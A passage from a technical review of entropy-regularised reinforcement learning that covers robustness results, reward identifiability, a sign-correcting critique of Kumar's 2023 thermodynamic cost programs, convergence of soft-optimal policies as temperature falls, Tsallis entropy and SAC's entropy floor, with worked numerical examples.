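Eysenbach and Levine do prove a result about dynamics, but with more conditions. It requires positive rewards, and it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case reward. To maximise this bound for a reward r over T steps, the agent must train on a different, "pessimistic" reward,

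(1/T) ln r(s, a) + the entropy of the next state.

Since the agent also maximises policy entropy, the result is about program C with path entropy and the logarithm of the reward. The transition term drops out only when transitions are equally noisy for every state and action. Otherwise, the agent needs a good model of the dynamics to compute the reward, even though the reward is meant to protect it from errors in that model.

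The set of dynamics also differs from the usual ones in robust control. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge this and say that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust to the usual sets. In a linear example, an opponent who shifts the next state must also make it noisier, or the penalty is infinite.

Their experiments on dynamics were still encouraging. In a task where a robot inserts a peg into a hole, they searched for the worst displacement of the hole. For small displacements, policies trained with and without entropy both succeeded nearly every time. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the policy trained with entropy succeeded, and beyond that neither did. When they knocked a puck off course 20 steps into a pushing task, only the policy with the largest entropy weight coped with the larger disturbances. These policies probably did better because they had learned several routes to the goal, some of which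 still worked. But the peg task used its normal reward rather than the pessimistic one, so its result is better evidence for training with entropy than for the theorem.

Mai and Jaillet, in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2021), start from the opposite observation, that soft-optimal policies are sensitive to the transition probabilities. They give the opponent a separate set of possible transitions for each state and action. In terms of costs, Q becomes

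Qₜ(s, a) = cₜ(s, a) + the largest E[Fₜ₊₁(next state)] over the allowed transitions,

and the rest of the soft Bellman equation keeps its form. In Mahajan's example at τ = 1, the controller at position 1 with two steps to go pushes half the time if a push reaches 0 with probability 0.75. If that probability could be as low as 0.65, pushing costs 0.4 more in the worst case, and the robust controller pushes only 40% of the time. When a bound on KL divergence defines each set, the extra computation is modest, growing only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

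### Many costs fit the same behaviour

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), an earlier version of Eysenbach and Levine's work, contains the converse result that, for any set of reward functions, the policy with the best worst case over that set is soft-optimal for some reward function. The proof uses the reward ln π(a | s), where π is that policy, so one must already know the policy to write the reward down. The construction also works for any other policy that gives every action a positive probability, whether or not it is robust.

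Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the reward functions that fit a given policy. In terms of costs and a finite horizon, choose any numbers Fₜ(s) for the states at each step, keeping the values after the last step fixed, and set

cₜ(s, a) = Fₜ(s) − E[ Fₜ₊₁(next state) ] − τ ln πₜ(a | s).

Then Qₜ(s, a) = Fₜ(s) − τ ln πₜ(a | s), and substituting this into the soft Bellman equation gives π as the soft-optimal policy and F as the free energy. In Mahajan's example, each step has ten costs, one for each position and action. The policy has only five independent probabilities at each step, which leaves five costs undetermined. An observer who does not know τ cannot determine the scale of the costs either.

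The choice matters when the environment changes. With two steps to go, the controller at position 1 pushes half the time because the charge for pushing equals the expected saving on the next step. An observer could instead set every F to zero and conclude that the controller ignores the future and that pushing and drifting cost the same. Both accounts fit the behaviour perfectly. But if a push always reached 0, the controller would push 73% of the time under the true costs, while the observer's account would still predict 50%.

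Seeing the controller in both environments would therefore rule out the alternative. Cao and colleagues prove, for infinite horizons, that the policies in two environments with the same rewards determine those rewards up to a constant if the transitions or discount factors differ enough. If the environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the rewards. For a single environment, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* selects one of the compatible reward functions by least squares and bounds the error in estimating it from finite data.

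## 2023: the claim that the formulations meet when the target equals the optimal value

Kumar's preprint, posted in June 2023, is about decision-makers who do not know the transition probabilities. A doctor, for example, may not know how a patient will respond to a drug when treatment starts, so each dose both treats the patient and reveals something about the response. Kumar describes a framework that one can read as either a maximum-entropy program or a cost program with information terms.

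The idea goes back to a dissertation, *Information theoretic learning methods for Markov decision processes with parametric uncertainty* (Kumar, 2018), whose last chapter has almost the same section headings as the preprint. The first chapter handles the doctor's trade-off with a ratio, the squared expected regret divided by the information that the coming states are expected to give about the true probabilities. Regret is the reward lost by not following the best policy for those probabilities. The decision-maker samples a policy from the distribution that minimises this ratio. Kumar came to see the ratio as somewhat ad hoc and wanted an objective derived from the system's dynamics.

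Kumar states, for both KL control and a program derived from thermodynamics, that the entropy program's policy is optimal for the cost program when the target K equals the optimal value V\*. Testing this claim requires knowing what V\* includes.

### KL control: three possible targets

For KL control, Kumar uses Todorov's model with τ = 1, where a(s′ | s) is the controlled probability of the next state and p(s′ | s) is the reference probability. Kumar's V\*(s) is the smallest attainable total of state costs and divergences, so it is a free energy, not a minimum expected cost. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* also includes the divergence in the value function. Below, F(s) denotes the free energy, to distinguish it from the minimum expected cost.

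Kumar then minimises the divergence of a from p subject to V(s) = K and concludes that K = F(s) gives the KL-control policy a\*. Whether this is true depends on whether V(s) in the constraint includes the divergence.

Suppose it does. If the controller chooses a in state s and acts optimally afterwards, the total is

F(s) + KL(a ‖ a\*).

*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* derives the same decomposition, with rewards instead of costs. The total can therefore equal F(s) only if a = a\*. The two programs agree only because a single policy satisfies this constraint, so even maximising the divergence under it would give the same answer.

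Now suppose that K limits the expected cost alone. The target that recovers a\* is then the free energy minus the divergence that a\* incurs. Take Todorov's coin toss again, with outcomes that cost 0 and 1 and a uniform reference:

| Target for expected cost | Source of the target | Probabilities of the outcomes costing 0 and 1 | KL divergence | Cost plus divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | minimum expected cost | 1, 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
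| 0.269 | expected cost of a\* | 0.731, 0.269 | 0.111 | 0.380 |
| 0.380 | free energy | 0.620, 0.380 | 0.029 | 0.409 |

Using the free energy, 0.380, as the cost target gives the policy in the last row. That policy is optimal at a temperature of 2.04, but the target was computed at a temperature of 1. With two outcomes, the expected cost determines the probabilities, so optimising a different entropy or divergence cannot fix the mismatch.

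The error can be larger over several steps. In the KL version of Mahajan's walk, a controller at position 1 with two steps to go has a free energy of 1.675, the sum of 1.072 in expected cost and 0.603 in divergence. If the expected-cost target is set to 1.675, the system moves to position 0 with probability 83.1%, compared with 98.2% under a\*.

With an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty, the same mistake sets a target that no policy can meet. For outcomes costing 0 and 1 at τ = 1, the free energy is −0.313, but no policy has an expected cost below 0. In general, a KL penalty can only raise the free energy above the minimum expected cost, and an entropy bonus can only lower it. With a KL penalty, the free energy equals the expected cost of a\* only when a\* never departs from the reference.

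Kumar's derivation also has a slip that hides this distinction. The Lagrangian solution multiplies p(s′ | s) by exp(−μV(s)), where s is the *current* state. This factor is the same for every next state, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised, and the result is a = p, which means no control at all. Using the free energy of the next state instead gives

a(s′ | s) ∝ p(s′ | s) exp(−μF(s′)),

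which is the KL-control policy when μ = 1. The constraint must then fix the expected value of F(s′), and its target must be F(s) minus both the current state's cost and the divergence of a\* from p. Kumar likens the result to Saridis's theorem, which also holds only when the target itself is at its minimum.

### From the second law to a cost program

The thermodynamic program starts with a physical system in contact with a heat bath. Let W be the average work done on the system, and suppose the system's physical free energy is the same at the start and end. The ordinary second law then requires W ≥ 0, but the controller of a Szilard engine can make W negative by measuring the system.

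Ito and Sagawa (2013), in *Information Thermodynamics on Causal Networks*, derived a version of the law for a system that interacts with others, such as a controller's memory. Entropy production, σ, is the change in the entropy of the system plus that of the heat bath. The generalised law is

E[σ] ≥ Θ, where Θ = I_fin − I_ini − I_tr.

Here I_ini is the mutual information between the system's initial state and whatever influenced it, I_tr is the transfer entropy from the system to the others during the process, and I_fin is the mutual information between the system's final state and the others' history. Ito and Sagawa prove this by showing that E[σ] − Θ is a KL divergence between the probabilities of actual histories and probabilities built from time-reversed transitions, so it cannot be negative.

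Kumar identifies the physical system with the state of an MDP and the other system with the decision-maker. Expected cost takes the place of work, and the temperature of the heat bath becomes τ. The initial state is known, so I_ini is zero. Kumar's cost program is then to minimise

J − τ I_tr + τ I_fin,

and the entropy program is to maximise I_tr − I_fin subject to J = K. For the case I_fin = 0, Kumar refers the reader to Tanaka and colleagues for the solution.

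When Kumar compares KL control with the second law, "work" means cost plus divergence, but here it means expected cost alone. The natural reading of V\* therefore changes from a free energy to the minimum expected cost.

### The sign of the information term

The reference to Tanaka and colleagues is a problem because they minimise J *plus* τ times the transfer entropy. Their formulation penalises the controller for information, while Kumar's cost program rewards it.

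The preprint states E[σ] ≥ Θ correctly. When the system starts and ends in thermal equilibrium with no change in free energy, σ averages W/τ, so the next line should be W ≥ τΘ. Kumar writes W ≥ −τΘ instead. The slip probably comes from an earlier inequality in the preprint, W ≥ −τI, where I is the information gained from one measurement. Kumar replaces I with Θ, but the two have opposite signs. Kumar relies on Ito and Sagawa's 2015 chapter, *Information flow and entropy production on Bayesian networks*, which describes −Θ as the information available about the system.

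The Szilard engine shows which sign is right. One error-free measurement gives ln 2 nats, and no correlation remains at the end, so Θ = −ln 2. The correct inequality is W ≥ −τ ln 2, and the engine reaches this limit if the barrier moves slowly enough. Kumar's inequality would require W ≥ +τ ln 2, so the engine would consume work instead of supplying it. The bound in Hartich, Barato and Seifert's *Stochastic thermodynamics of bipartite systems* (2014) and the engine inequality that Tanaka and colleagues use both have the same sign as Ito and Sagawa's.

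Ito and Sagawa's chapter also shows that the final correlation need not be zero. If the system ends in thermal equilibrium *given the controller's record*, E[σ] equals W/τ + I_fin. The final correlation then appears on both sides of the generalised law and cancels, leaving

W + τ I_tr ≥ 0.

The left-hand side, with J for W, is the objective of Tanaka and colleagues.

The match also depends on whether the decision-maker's variable is a policy or an action. Kumar describes it as a policy, which the decision-maker can redraw at every step, whereas Tanaka and colleagues measure the information in the actions. If a decision-maker always keeps the policy "copy the state", the policy carries no information about the states, although every action reveals the state completely. If transfer entropy counted only information in the choice of policy, a decision-maker who knew the transition probabilities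 could keep a cost-optimal deterministic policy throughout with zero transfer entropy. The corrected program would then reduce to program A. It matches the problem of Tanaka and colleagues only if one reads Kumar's variable as an action.

### What a reward for information does

Suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the next state is independent of the current state and the action. In either state, action 0 has cost 0 and action 1 has cost 0.1. The decision-maker has no use for information and should always take action 0. But at τ = 1, a policy that takes action 0 in one state and action 1 in the other does better under Kumar's cost program. Its expected cost is 0.05 and it receives a reward of 0.693 for revealing the state, for a total of −0.643, compared with zero for always taking action 0.

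This is also a counterexample to the claim with the signs as Kumar printed them. The minimum expected cost is 0. At K = 0, the entropy program can only return the policy that always takes action 0, and that policy does not solve the printed cost program.

The entropy program needs the same correction: it should minimise transfer entropy at a given expected cost. Suppose again that the two states are equally likely, and that an action costs 1 if it fails to match the state. At K = 0.269, the decision-maker can divide the errors between the states in any way that averages 26.9%. The policy that maximises the information makes all its errors in one state, where it is wrong 53.8% of the time, and its actions carry 0.195 nats. The policy that minimises the information is wrong equally often in both states, and its actions carry 0.111 nats. Only the second policy solves the problem of Tanaka and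 colleagues at τ = 1.

A reward for information is more reasonable when the decision-maker is still learning. Kumar's other thermodynamic program replaces the policy with the decision-maker's estimate of an unknown parameter. With the sign as printed, the program rewards observations that change the estimate. This would encourage the doctor to try informative doses, much as the ratio in the dissertation does, but the second law does not justify the reward. In the physical inequality, information is valuable because it lets the controller extract more work, and W already includes that benefit. With the correct sign, the program would discourage informative doses unless they lowered later costs by more than the penalty for information.

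Even with the right sign, the second law is more a motivation for the cost program than a derivation of it, because costs in an MDP need not be work. Subtracting 10 from every step's cost leaves the best policy over a fixed horizon unchanged, but can easily make J + τ I_tr negative. Kumar acknowledges that the framework requires conditions on the process, gives detailed balance (a form of reversibility) as a sufficient one, and leaves the necessary ones to future work. The temperature is also no longer a measurable property of a heat bath, and Kumar suggests estimating it from a case whose solution is known.

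The second law also does not single out transfer entropy as the quantity to penalize. For two systems that influence each other step by step, Ito and Sagawa obtain a tighter bound by summing, over the steps, how much the system's own transition changes its mutual information with the other system. A designer who wanted the penalty to reflect the physical limit as closely as possible would have a reason to use that sum instead.

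### The corrected claim

Let π\* be a policy that minimises J + τ I_tr at some τ > 0, and set the target to

K = J(π\*) = (the minimum of J + τ I_tr) − τ I_tr(π\*).

Then π\* also minimises transfer entropy among all policies with expected cost K, for the same reason that a soft-optimal policy solves program B at its own expected cost. In the matching example at τ = 1, the target K is 0.380 − 0.111 = 0.269. Setting K to the minimum total of 0.380 would give a policy that matches the state 62% of the time instead of 73.1%.

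The converse can fail because the problem is not always convex. In the two-step example of Tanaka and colleagues, no τ matches a target of 0.3.

When K is the minimum expected cost, every feasible policy is cost-optimal, as with maximum entropy at the same target. The corrected entropy program selects a feasible policy that uses the least information. In the matching example, the only feasible policy is to copy the state, which uses ln 2 nats. Kumar's statement is therefore true if "optimal" refers to expected cost alone. It is generally false for the cost program with its information term, except in problems where a fixed list of actions is cost-optimal. In the matching example at τ = 1, copying has a total of 0.693, while the minimum is 0.380. At every other positive temperature, some less reliable policy also has a lower total than copying.

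## 1994 to 2026: how close the policies are when the target is near the optimum

An entropy-maximising policy attains the minimum expected cost only when the target K equals V*. Most designers who want any randomness set K higher, so it matters how quickly this policy converges to the cost-minimising one as K approaches V*, or as the temperature τ falls.

Define the cost gap of an action as Qₜ*(s, a) − Vₜ*(s). This is the extra cost of taking action a in state s at step t and acting optimally from then on, so an optimal action has a gap of zero. For any policy π,

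J(π) = V* + E[ sum of the gaps of the actions taken ].

On average, each gap equals the cost of the step plus the change in V* over that step. When the gaps are added up over a run, the intermediate values of V* cancel, which leaves the total cost minus V*. If Δ is the smallest gap above zero, a policy with expected cost K therefore takes, on average, at most (K − V*)/Δ non-optimal actions per run.

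With two actions that cost 0 and 1, a target of 0.01 therefore allows the costlier action only 1% of the time. But if the actions cost 0 and 0.001, a target of 0.0005 allows the costlier action half the time. When Δ is small, two policies can have nearly the same expected cost and still behave very differently.

### Two bounds on the excess cost

A simple bound follows from the definition of the soft-optimal policy π_τ. It minimises J − τH, so for any cost-optimal policy π*,

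J(π_τ) − τH(π_τ) ≤ V* − τH(π*).

Rearranging gives

J(π_τ) − V* ≤ τ[ H(π_τ) − H(π*) ] ≤ τT ln n,

where n is the number of actions. The argument hardly uses the form of the entropy. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, proved a version for discounted problems and any strongly convex penalty whose values lie between L and U. The excess cost is then at most (U − L)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For Shannon entropy this is τ ln n/(1 − γ).

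The true excess is usually far smaller. With two actions whose costs differ by Δ, the soft-optimal policy takes the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(Δ/τ)), so the excess is Δ/(1 + exp(Δ/τ)). For Δ = 1:

| τ | Excess expected cost | τ × entropy of the policy | Simple bound, τ ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.582 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.183 | 0.347 |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 0.0080 | 0.139 |
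| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.000050 | 0.069 |

The bound is loose mostly because it replaces the policy's entropy with its largest possible value. As τ falls, the policy becomes less random, so it has less entropy to offset the extra cost.

A similar bound holds over several steps. Suppose k steps remain after the current one. The entropy of later choices can lower Q by at most τk ln n, and the free energy is never above V*, so the formula for the soft-optimal policy gives

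πₜ(a | s) ≤ nᵏ exp(−gap/τ).

Putting this into the formula for J, for τ ≤ Δ, gives

J(π_τ) − V* ≤ (nᵀ − 1) Δ exp(−Δ/τ).

For a single choice between two actions at τ = 0.2, this bound is 0.00674 and the true excess is 0.00669. The factor nᵀ is pessimistic over long horizons because it covers the case where non-optimal actions lead to ties at every later step and optimal actions lead to none.

Because of the exponential, the temperature is also a poor guide to how far K is from V*. In the two-action example, a target 0.001 above V* corresponds to τ = 0.145 and one 0.000001 above it to τ = 0.072, so moving the target a thousand times closer only halves the temperature.

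### The general theorems

The exponential rate was proved for linear programs before most of the work on entropy in MDPs. Cominetti and Sanmartin (1994), in *Asymptotic Analysis of the Exponential Penalty Trajectory in Linear-Programming*, studied linear programs that replace each constraint with an exponential penalty. The dual of such a program is essentially a linear program with an entropy bonus. They proved that the dual's solution approaches an optimal solution of the linear program without the bonus exponentially fast as the entropy weight goes to zero, but their proof does not give the size of the exponent.

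Weed (2018), in *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming*, supplied the constants. The result covers any linear program with non-negative variables and a bounded feasible set, and it uses three quantities:

- D, the difference in cost between the best vertex (corner) of the feasible set and the next best;
- R, the largest possible sum of the variables;
- E, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the feasible set.

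If τ ≤ D/(R + E), the excess cost is at most

D exp( −D/(τR) + (R + E)/R ).

The proof writes the entropy-penalised solution as a mixture of an optimal point and non-optimal vertices, with total weight w on those vertices. The excess is at least Dw. By the simple bound, it is also at most τ times the entropy gained, which for small w is at most about Rw ln(1/w) plus a multiple of w. These two bounds together require ln(1/w) to be at least about D/(τR), so w is exponentially small.

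For a single choice among n actions, R = 1 and E = ln n, so the bound becomes e·n·D·exp(−D/τ). For two actions with D = 1 and τ = 0.2, the bound is 0.037, which is above the true value of 0.0067 but well below the simple bound.

Weed also shows that nothing much better is possible in general, using an example with one zero-cost action and n − 1 actions that all have the same positive cost. With a million actions and a cost of 1, the excess is 0.978 at τ = 0.1, so the policy is hardly better than always taking a costly action. At τ = 0.05 the excess is 0.002. The excess stays high until τ falls to around 1/ln n, because the many costly actions together carry so much entropy, and then it drops sharply.

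An MDP is a linear program in its occupancy measure, so Weed's theorem applies to it, but with two drawbacks. First, the entropy is that of the whole occupancy measure, so it also rewards the decision-maker for spreading out over states. Second, the vertices are deterministic policies, so D can be tiny. If two policies differ only in a state that the process reaches once in a thousand runs, their expected costs differ by a thousandth of the cost gap in that state.

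Müller and Cayci avoid both problems for discounted MDPs with policy entropy. Their exponent is the smallest cost gap Δ of any non-optimal action in any state, however rarely the process gets there. They multiply the total discounted cost by 1 − γ, which puts it on the scale of a single step. For τ ≤ 1 the excess is then at most

(2M/(1 − γ)) · τ⁻ᶜ · exp(−Δ(1/τ − 1)),

where M is the largest one-step cost in absolute value. The power c depends on how far the most random cost-optimal policy is from the reference policy, and for a uniform reference it is at most ln n/(1 − γ). The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, and every state must have a positive chance of a visit under every policy that uses all actions. A lower bound with the same exponential, but a different power of τ, shows that the exponent Δ is exact.

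The proof follows the soft-optimal policy as 1/τ increases. The logarithm of each action's probability falls at a rate equal to the extra expected cost of taking that action once and then returning to the current policy. This extra cost converges to the action's gap, which gives the factor exp(−gap/τ). The difference between the extra cost and the gap is of order τ, and integrating it over 1/τ gives a logarithm, which becomes the factor τ⁻ᶜ in the probability.

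That power seems to come from the method of proof. The value bounds of Geist and colleagues imply that later entropy can lower Q by at most γτ ln n/(1 − γ), so the multi-step argument above still holds with nᵏ replaced by the constant n^(γ/(1 − γ)).

The rate differs between actions. In Mahajan's example, with three steps to go, drifting at position 1 costs only 0.375 more than pushing. At τ = 0.1, the controller therefore still drifts there about 2% of the time, far more often than it makes the wasteful push on the last step.

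All these results need a smallest positive gap, and with a continuous range of actions there may not be one. In the linear-quadratic problem, the controller can always choose an action slightly closer to the best, and the excess is exactly mTτ/2, so it shrinks only linearly in τ. Weed notes that the simple rate is also the best possible for an infinite-dimensional version of the linear program. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* gives a case where the excess never shrinks. If the action is any number between 0 and 1, and every action costs 1 except ½, which costs 0, the soft-optimal policy is uniform at every temperature. It chooses ½ with probability zero, so its expected cost stays at 1 while V* is 0.

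Faster convergence in τ does not by itself make entropy a good way to solve program A. Weed reports experiments in which an entropy penalty made optimal-transport problems up to 10,000 times faster to solve, but the advantage disappears as τ falls. Müller and Cayci find a similar limitation for natural policy gradient, an algorithm that repeatedly raises the probability of actions that do better than average. If the designer picks τ for a budget of k iterations, their rate improves the guaranteed error from about (ln k)/k to roughly exp(−√k), up to constants in the exponent, but the same algorithm with no entropy term reaches a smaller error of roughly exp(−k).

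### Which optimal policy the limit selects

When several policies attain V*, the soft-optimal policy tends to the one with the most entropy as the temperature τ goes to zero. This follows from the simple bound, whose left-hand side is never negative, so H(π_τ) ≥ H(π*) for every cost-optimal π* at every temperature. In a finite MDP, expected cost and entropy are continuous in the occupancy measure, so the limit is cost-optimal and has at least as much entropy as any other cost-optimal policy.

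*Convergence Theorems* proves the corresponding result for an arbitrary reference policy, where the limit is the cost-optimal policy with the smallest KL divergence from the reference. This requires at least one cost-optimal policy with finite divergence. If the reference never takes an action that every cost-optimal policy takes, lowering τ cannot make the regularized policy take it.

The most random policy can treat tied actions very unequally. In a three-state example from the same paper, with a discount factor of 0.9, two actions tie in the first state, yet the computed soft-optimal policy ends up taking only one of them. In theory, every tied action keeps some probability in the limit, but that probability can be very small. Suppose one action leads to a state where two actions tie forever, and the other leads to a state with no ties. The later random choices add 9 ln 2 nats of discounted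 entropy, so the limit favours the first action by 2⁹ to 1, giving it a probability of 99.8%. Müller and Cayci at one point describe the limit as uniform over the optimal actions, which is not true in general.

A designer who wants equal treatment can use the two-temperature procedure from *Convergence Theorems*, which computes Q at a temperature σ and acts at a higher temperature τ. With a single temperature τ, the entropy of later choices changes Q by an amount proportional to τ. The policy formula divides Q by τ, so the distortion does not shrink as τ goes to zero. With two temperatures, it vanishes if σ/τ also goes to zero. If σ = τ², for example, it shrinks in proportion to τ.

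In the earlier example where only one of two equally good first actions leads to a second tie, the ordinary limit gives that action a probability of 2/3. With σ = τ², the odds are 2^τ to 1, so the probability is 51.7% at τ = 0.1 and tends to 1/2 as τ goes to 0.

The choice matters when the decision-maker cares about more than the average. In another of the paper's examples, one optimal action gives a certain total reward of 2, and another gives 0 or 4 with equal probability. Rounding errors can also determine the outcome. The simulations went down to τ = 10⁻⁹, where an error of 10⁻⁷ in Q, typical of 32-bit arithmetic, changes the log-odds between two actions by 100. The ordinary method produced different return distributions in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Decoupling made the results more stable, but rounding could still affect them.

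### When the most likely action is optimal

A designer may need only the policy's most likely action in each state to be cost-optimal, because always taking that action attains V* exactly, even though τ is positive.

On the last step this is true at every temperature, because nothing follows that could add entropy. Earlier on, the entropy of later choices can reverse the order, as when one action leads to a single option costing 1 and another to two options costing 1.2 each. The value bounds of Geist and colleagues lead to a sufficient condition. With k steps remaining after the current one, later entropy lowers the Q of a non-optimal action by at most τk ln n, and it cannot raise the Q of an optimal one. The optimal action is therefore more likely whenever

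τ < gap/(k ln n).

In the example, the gap is 0.2, k is 1 and n is 2, so the condition is τ < 0.289. The condition is also exact here, since the two actions are equally likely at τ = 0.289. For a discounted problem, γ/(1 − γ) replaces k.

To cover every step, τ must be below Δ/((T − 1) ln n). Because Δ depends on V*, a designer usually has to solve program A to find Δ. But if transitions are deterministic and costs are whole numbers, every gap is a whole number, so Δ is at least 1. In that case, with 50 steps and four actions, any τ below 0.0147 is low enough.

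Another condition on the target holds for any policy with expected cost K. Suppose only one action is optimal in a certain state, and the policy reaches this state at a given step with probability d. If K − V* is below dΔ/2, the policy must take the optimal action there more than half the time. For states that the process seldom reaches, the target must therefore be much closer to V* to guarantee this on its own.

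### Exact agreement at a positive temperature

With Shannon entropy, the optimal policy at a positive temperature τ is never cost-optimal if one action is worse than another in some reachable state. Suppose a policy never takes an action whose gap is Δ. Moving a small probability ε to that action raises the expected cost by εΔ and the entropy by about ε ln(1/ε). For any such τ, τ ln(1/ε) exceeds Δ once ε is small enough, so taking the worse action occasionally lowers the expected cost minus τ times the entropy.

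Other measures of randomness do not have this infinite initial slope. Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization*, use a form of Tsallis entropy, (1 − Σp²)/2, which also comes from statistical physics. With two actions it equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the worse one. The decision-maker minimises

pΔ − τp(1 − p),

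which gives p = (1 − Δ/τ)/2 when τ is above Δ, and p = 0 otherwise. At any temperature up to Δ, the policy is exactly the cost-optimal one.

Müller and Cayci also analyse penalties that are steeper than Shannon entropy near zero. One of them amounts to a bonus of τ Σ ln p, which goes to minus infinity if any action loses all its probability. With this bonus the excess falls only in proportion to τ. For Δ = 1, the three measures give the worse action these probabilities:

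| τ | Logarithmic bonus | Shannon entropy | Tsallis entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.438 | 0.378 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.382 | 0.269 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.161 | 0.0067 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.000045 | 0 |

Li, Yang and Zhang (2019), in *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning*, give the general test for whether a bonus lets the optimal policy eliminate actions. If the bonus has an infinite slope at probability zero, every action keeps some probability. If the slope is finite, a low enough temperature eliminates the worse actions. Tsallis entropy is one of many bonuses with a finite slope, and Li and colleagues build others from exponential and trigonometric functions. They state that the policy shrinks to one action per state as τ goes to zero, which holds only if no actions tie. Under Tsallis entropy, two tied actions in a single decision each keep a probability of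 1/2.

When there are more than two actions, they gain positive probability one at a time as τ rises. Lee and colleagues' condition, written in terms of costs, is that an action has positive probability only if τ exceeds the sum of the differences between its Q and the Q of each lower-cost action. For costs of 0, 1 and 2, the middle action gains positive probability once τ exceeds 1, and the most costly once τ exceeds 3. At τ = 2, the probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

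The policies also agree exactly over several steps if each state has only one optimal action at each step and τ is at most Δ. On the last step the policy is deterministic and the entropy bonus is zero, so the costs to come are the ordinary ones. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step. This condition does not get stricter as the horizon grows, unlike the condition for the most likely action under Shannon entropy.

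Ties make it stricter, because a later tie does earn a bonus, of at most τ(n − 1)/(2n) per step. A non-optimal action with k steps to follow is certain to have zero probability if

τ[ 1 + k(n − 1)/(2n) ] ≤ gap.

In the example with two options costing 1.2, the policy is exactly cost-optimal up to τ = 0.16.

Lee and colleagues also compare worst-case bounds for discounted problems with n actions. With Tsallis entropy, the excess is at most τ(n − 1)/(2n(1 − γ)), which never exceeds τ/(2(1 − γ)). The Shannon bound, τ ln n/(1 − γ), keeps growing with n. To test this, they simulated a unicycle steering towards a goal and divided its range of actions more and more finely. The excess levelled off under Tsallis entropy and grew roughly logarithmically under Shannon entropy.

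The comparison somewhat favors Tsallis entropy, because the same τ gives randomness less weight under Tsallis entropy than under Shannon entropy. With a million actions, Shannon entropy can reach 13.8 nats, while this Tsallis entropy cannot exceed 0.5. In a separate test with 25 actions, the share of actions the policies used rose from 24% to 99% under Tsallis entropy and from 79% to 100% under Shannon entropy as τ increased from 0.1 to 100. In theory the Shannon figure is always 100%, so the missing actions presumably had probabilities too small for the computer to register.

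Tsallis entropy changes which temperature corresponds to which target, but it does not make program B cost-optimal at any target above V*. With costs of 0 and 1, the largest Tsallis entropy at target K is K(1 − K). This curve has a slope of 1 at K = 0, where the Shannon curve is vertical, so all temperatures from 0 to 1 correspond to the target K = V* = 0.

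## 2018 to 2026: entropy and performance targets in learning systems

A controller that knows the costs and transition probabilities can compute its soft-optimal policy directly. A learning system has to estimate the value of actions from its own experience, and the randomness of its actions affects what experience it collects. Entropy can therefore change the final cost both by changing which policy is optimal and by affecting whether training finds a good policy. These effects can work in opposite directions, so it matters which of them an experiment measures.

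### Fixing entropy instead of cost

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a widely used algorithm that trains one neural network to choose actions and others to estimate their soft Q-values. Its first version needed a different temperature for each task, because tasks differ in the scale of their rewards. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, therefore replaced the fixed temperature with a floor h on entropy. With rewards written as negative costs, the problem is to

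minimise J(π) subject to E[ −ln πₜ(Aₜ | Sₜ) ] ≥ h at every step t.

This is program B with the objective and the constraint exchanged. If a single entropy floor, Th, applies to the whole run, the Lagrangian is J − τ(H − Th). The Lagrangian of program B is H − (J − K)/τ, and multiplying it by −τ gives J − K − τH, which differs from the first only by a constant. Both problems therefore lead to soft-optimal policies. For expected costs between V* and Kᵤ, a designer can reach the same policies by fixing either the entropy or the expected cost. Separate floors for each step give each step its own temperature, but the practical algorithm uses one temperature throughout.

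During training, SAC raises τ when the policy's entropy is below the floor and lowers τ when it is above. Less randomness usually allows a lower expected cost, so the entropy tends to settle at the floor. With this rule, SAC searches for the lowest-cost policy that meets the floor, and there is no benefit to exceeding it.

Haarnoja and colleagues applied the entropy floor to the average over states because they wanted the policy to explore where actions are similar and to be more deterministic where they differ a lot. Suppose two states are equally likely and each has two actions, the worse of which costs 1 more than the better in the first state and 5 more in the second. At τ = 1 the average entropy is 0.311 nats, nearly all of it from the first state, and the expected cost is 0.151 above the minimum. Requiring 0.311 nats in each state would raise that excess to 0.281.

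A designer who fixes the entropy gives up control of the expected cost. With two actions, an entropy floor of 0.325 nats makes the policy take the worse one a tenth of the time. If that action costs 1 more, the expected excess is 0.1, but if it costs 100 more, the expected excess is 10. A performance target of V* + 0.1 would instead limit the action that costs 100 more to one in a thousand decisions. With continuous actions, the floor fixes the size of the noise but not its effect on cost. In the linear system whose state doubles at each step, noise of variance 0.1 adds 0.1 to the expected cost on the last step but 0.262 per step over a long run.

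The designer can choose an entropy floor without knowing V*, whereas a performance target K may be impossible to meet. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes automatic tuning as the usual practice, and suggests a more conservative entropy target or an extra safety layer when safety is critical. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) keeps an entropy bonus but limits a separate safety cost. The multiplier on that cost rises when the average cost of the worst recent episodes exceeds the limit.

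On simulated robots, SAC matched other algorithms on the easier tasks, and learned faster and scored higher on the harder ones. A real four-legged robot learned to walk in about two hours and could then handle slopes and steps it had not encountered in training. For the simulated benchmarks, Haarnoja and colleagues scored the policy using its mean action instead of randomly sampled actions. Those scores are therefore evidence that entropy helps training find good actions, but they don't measure how much performance is lost by acting randomly after training.

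### Performance floors with varied behaviour

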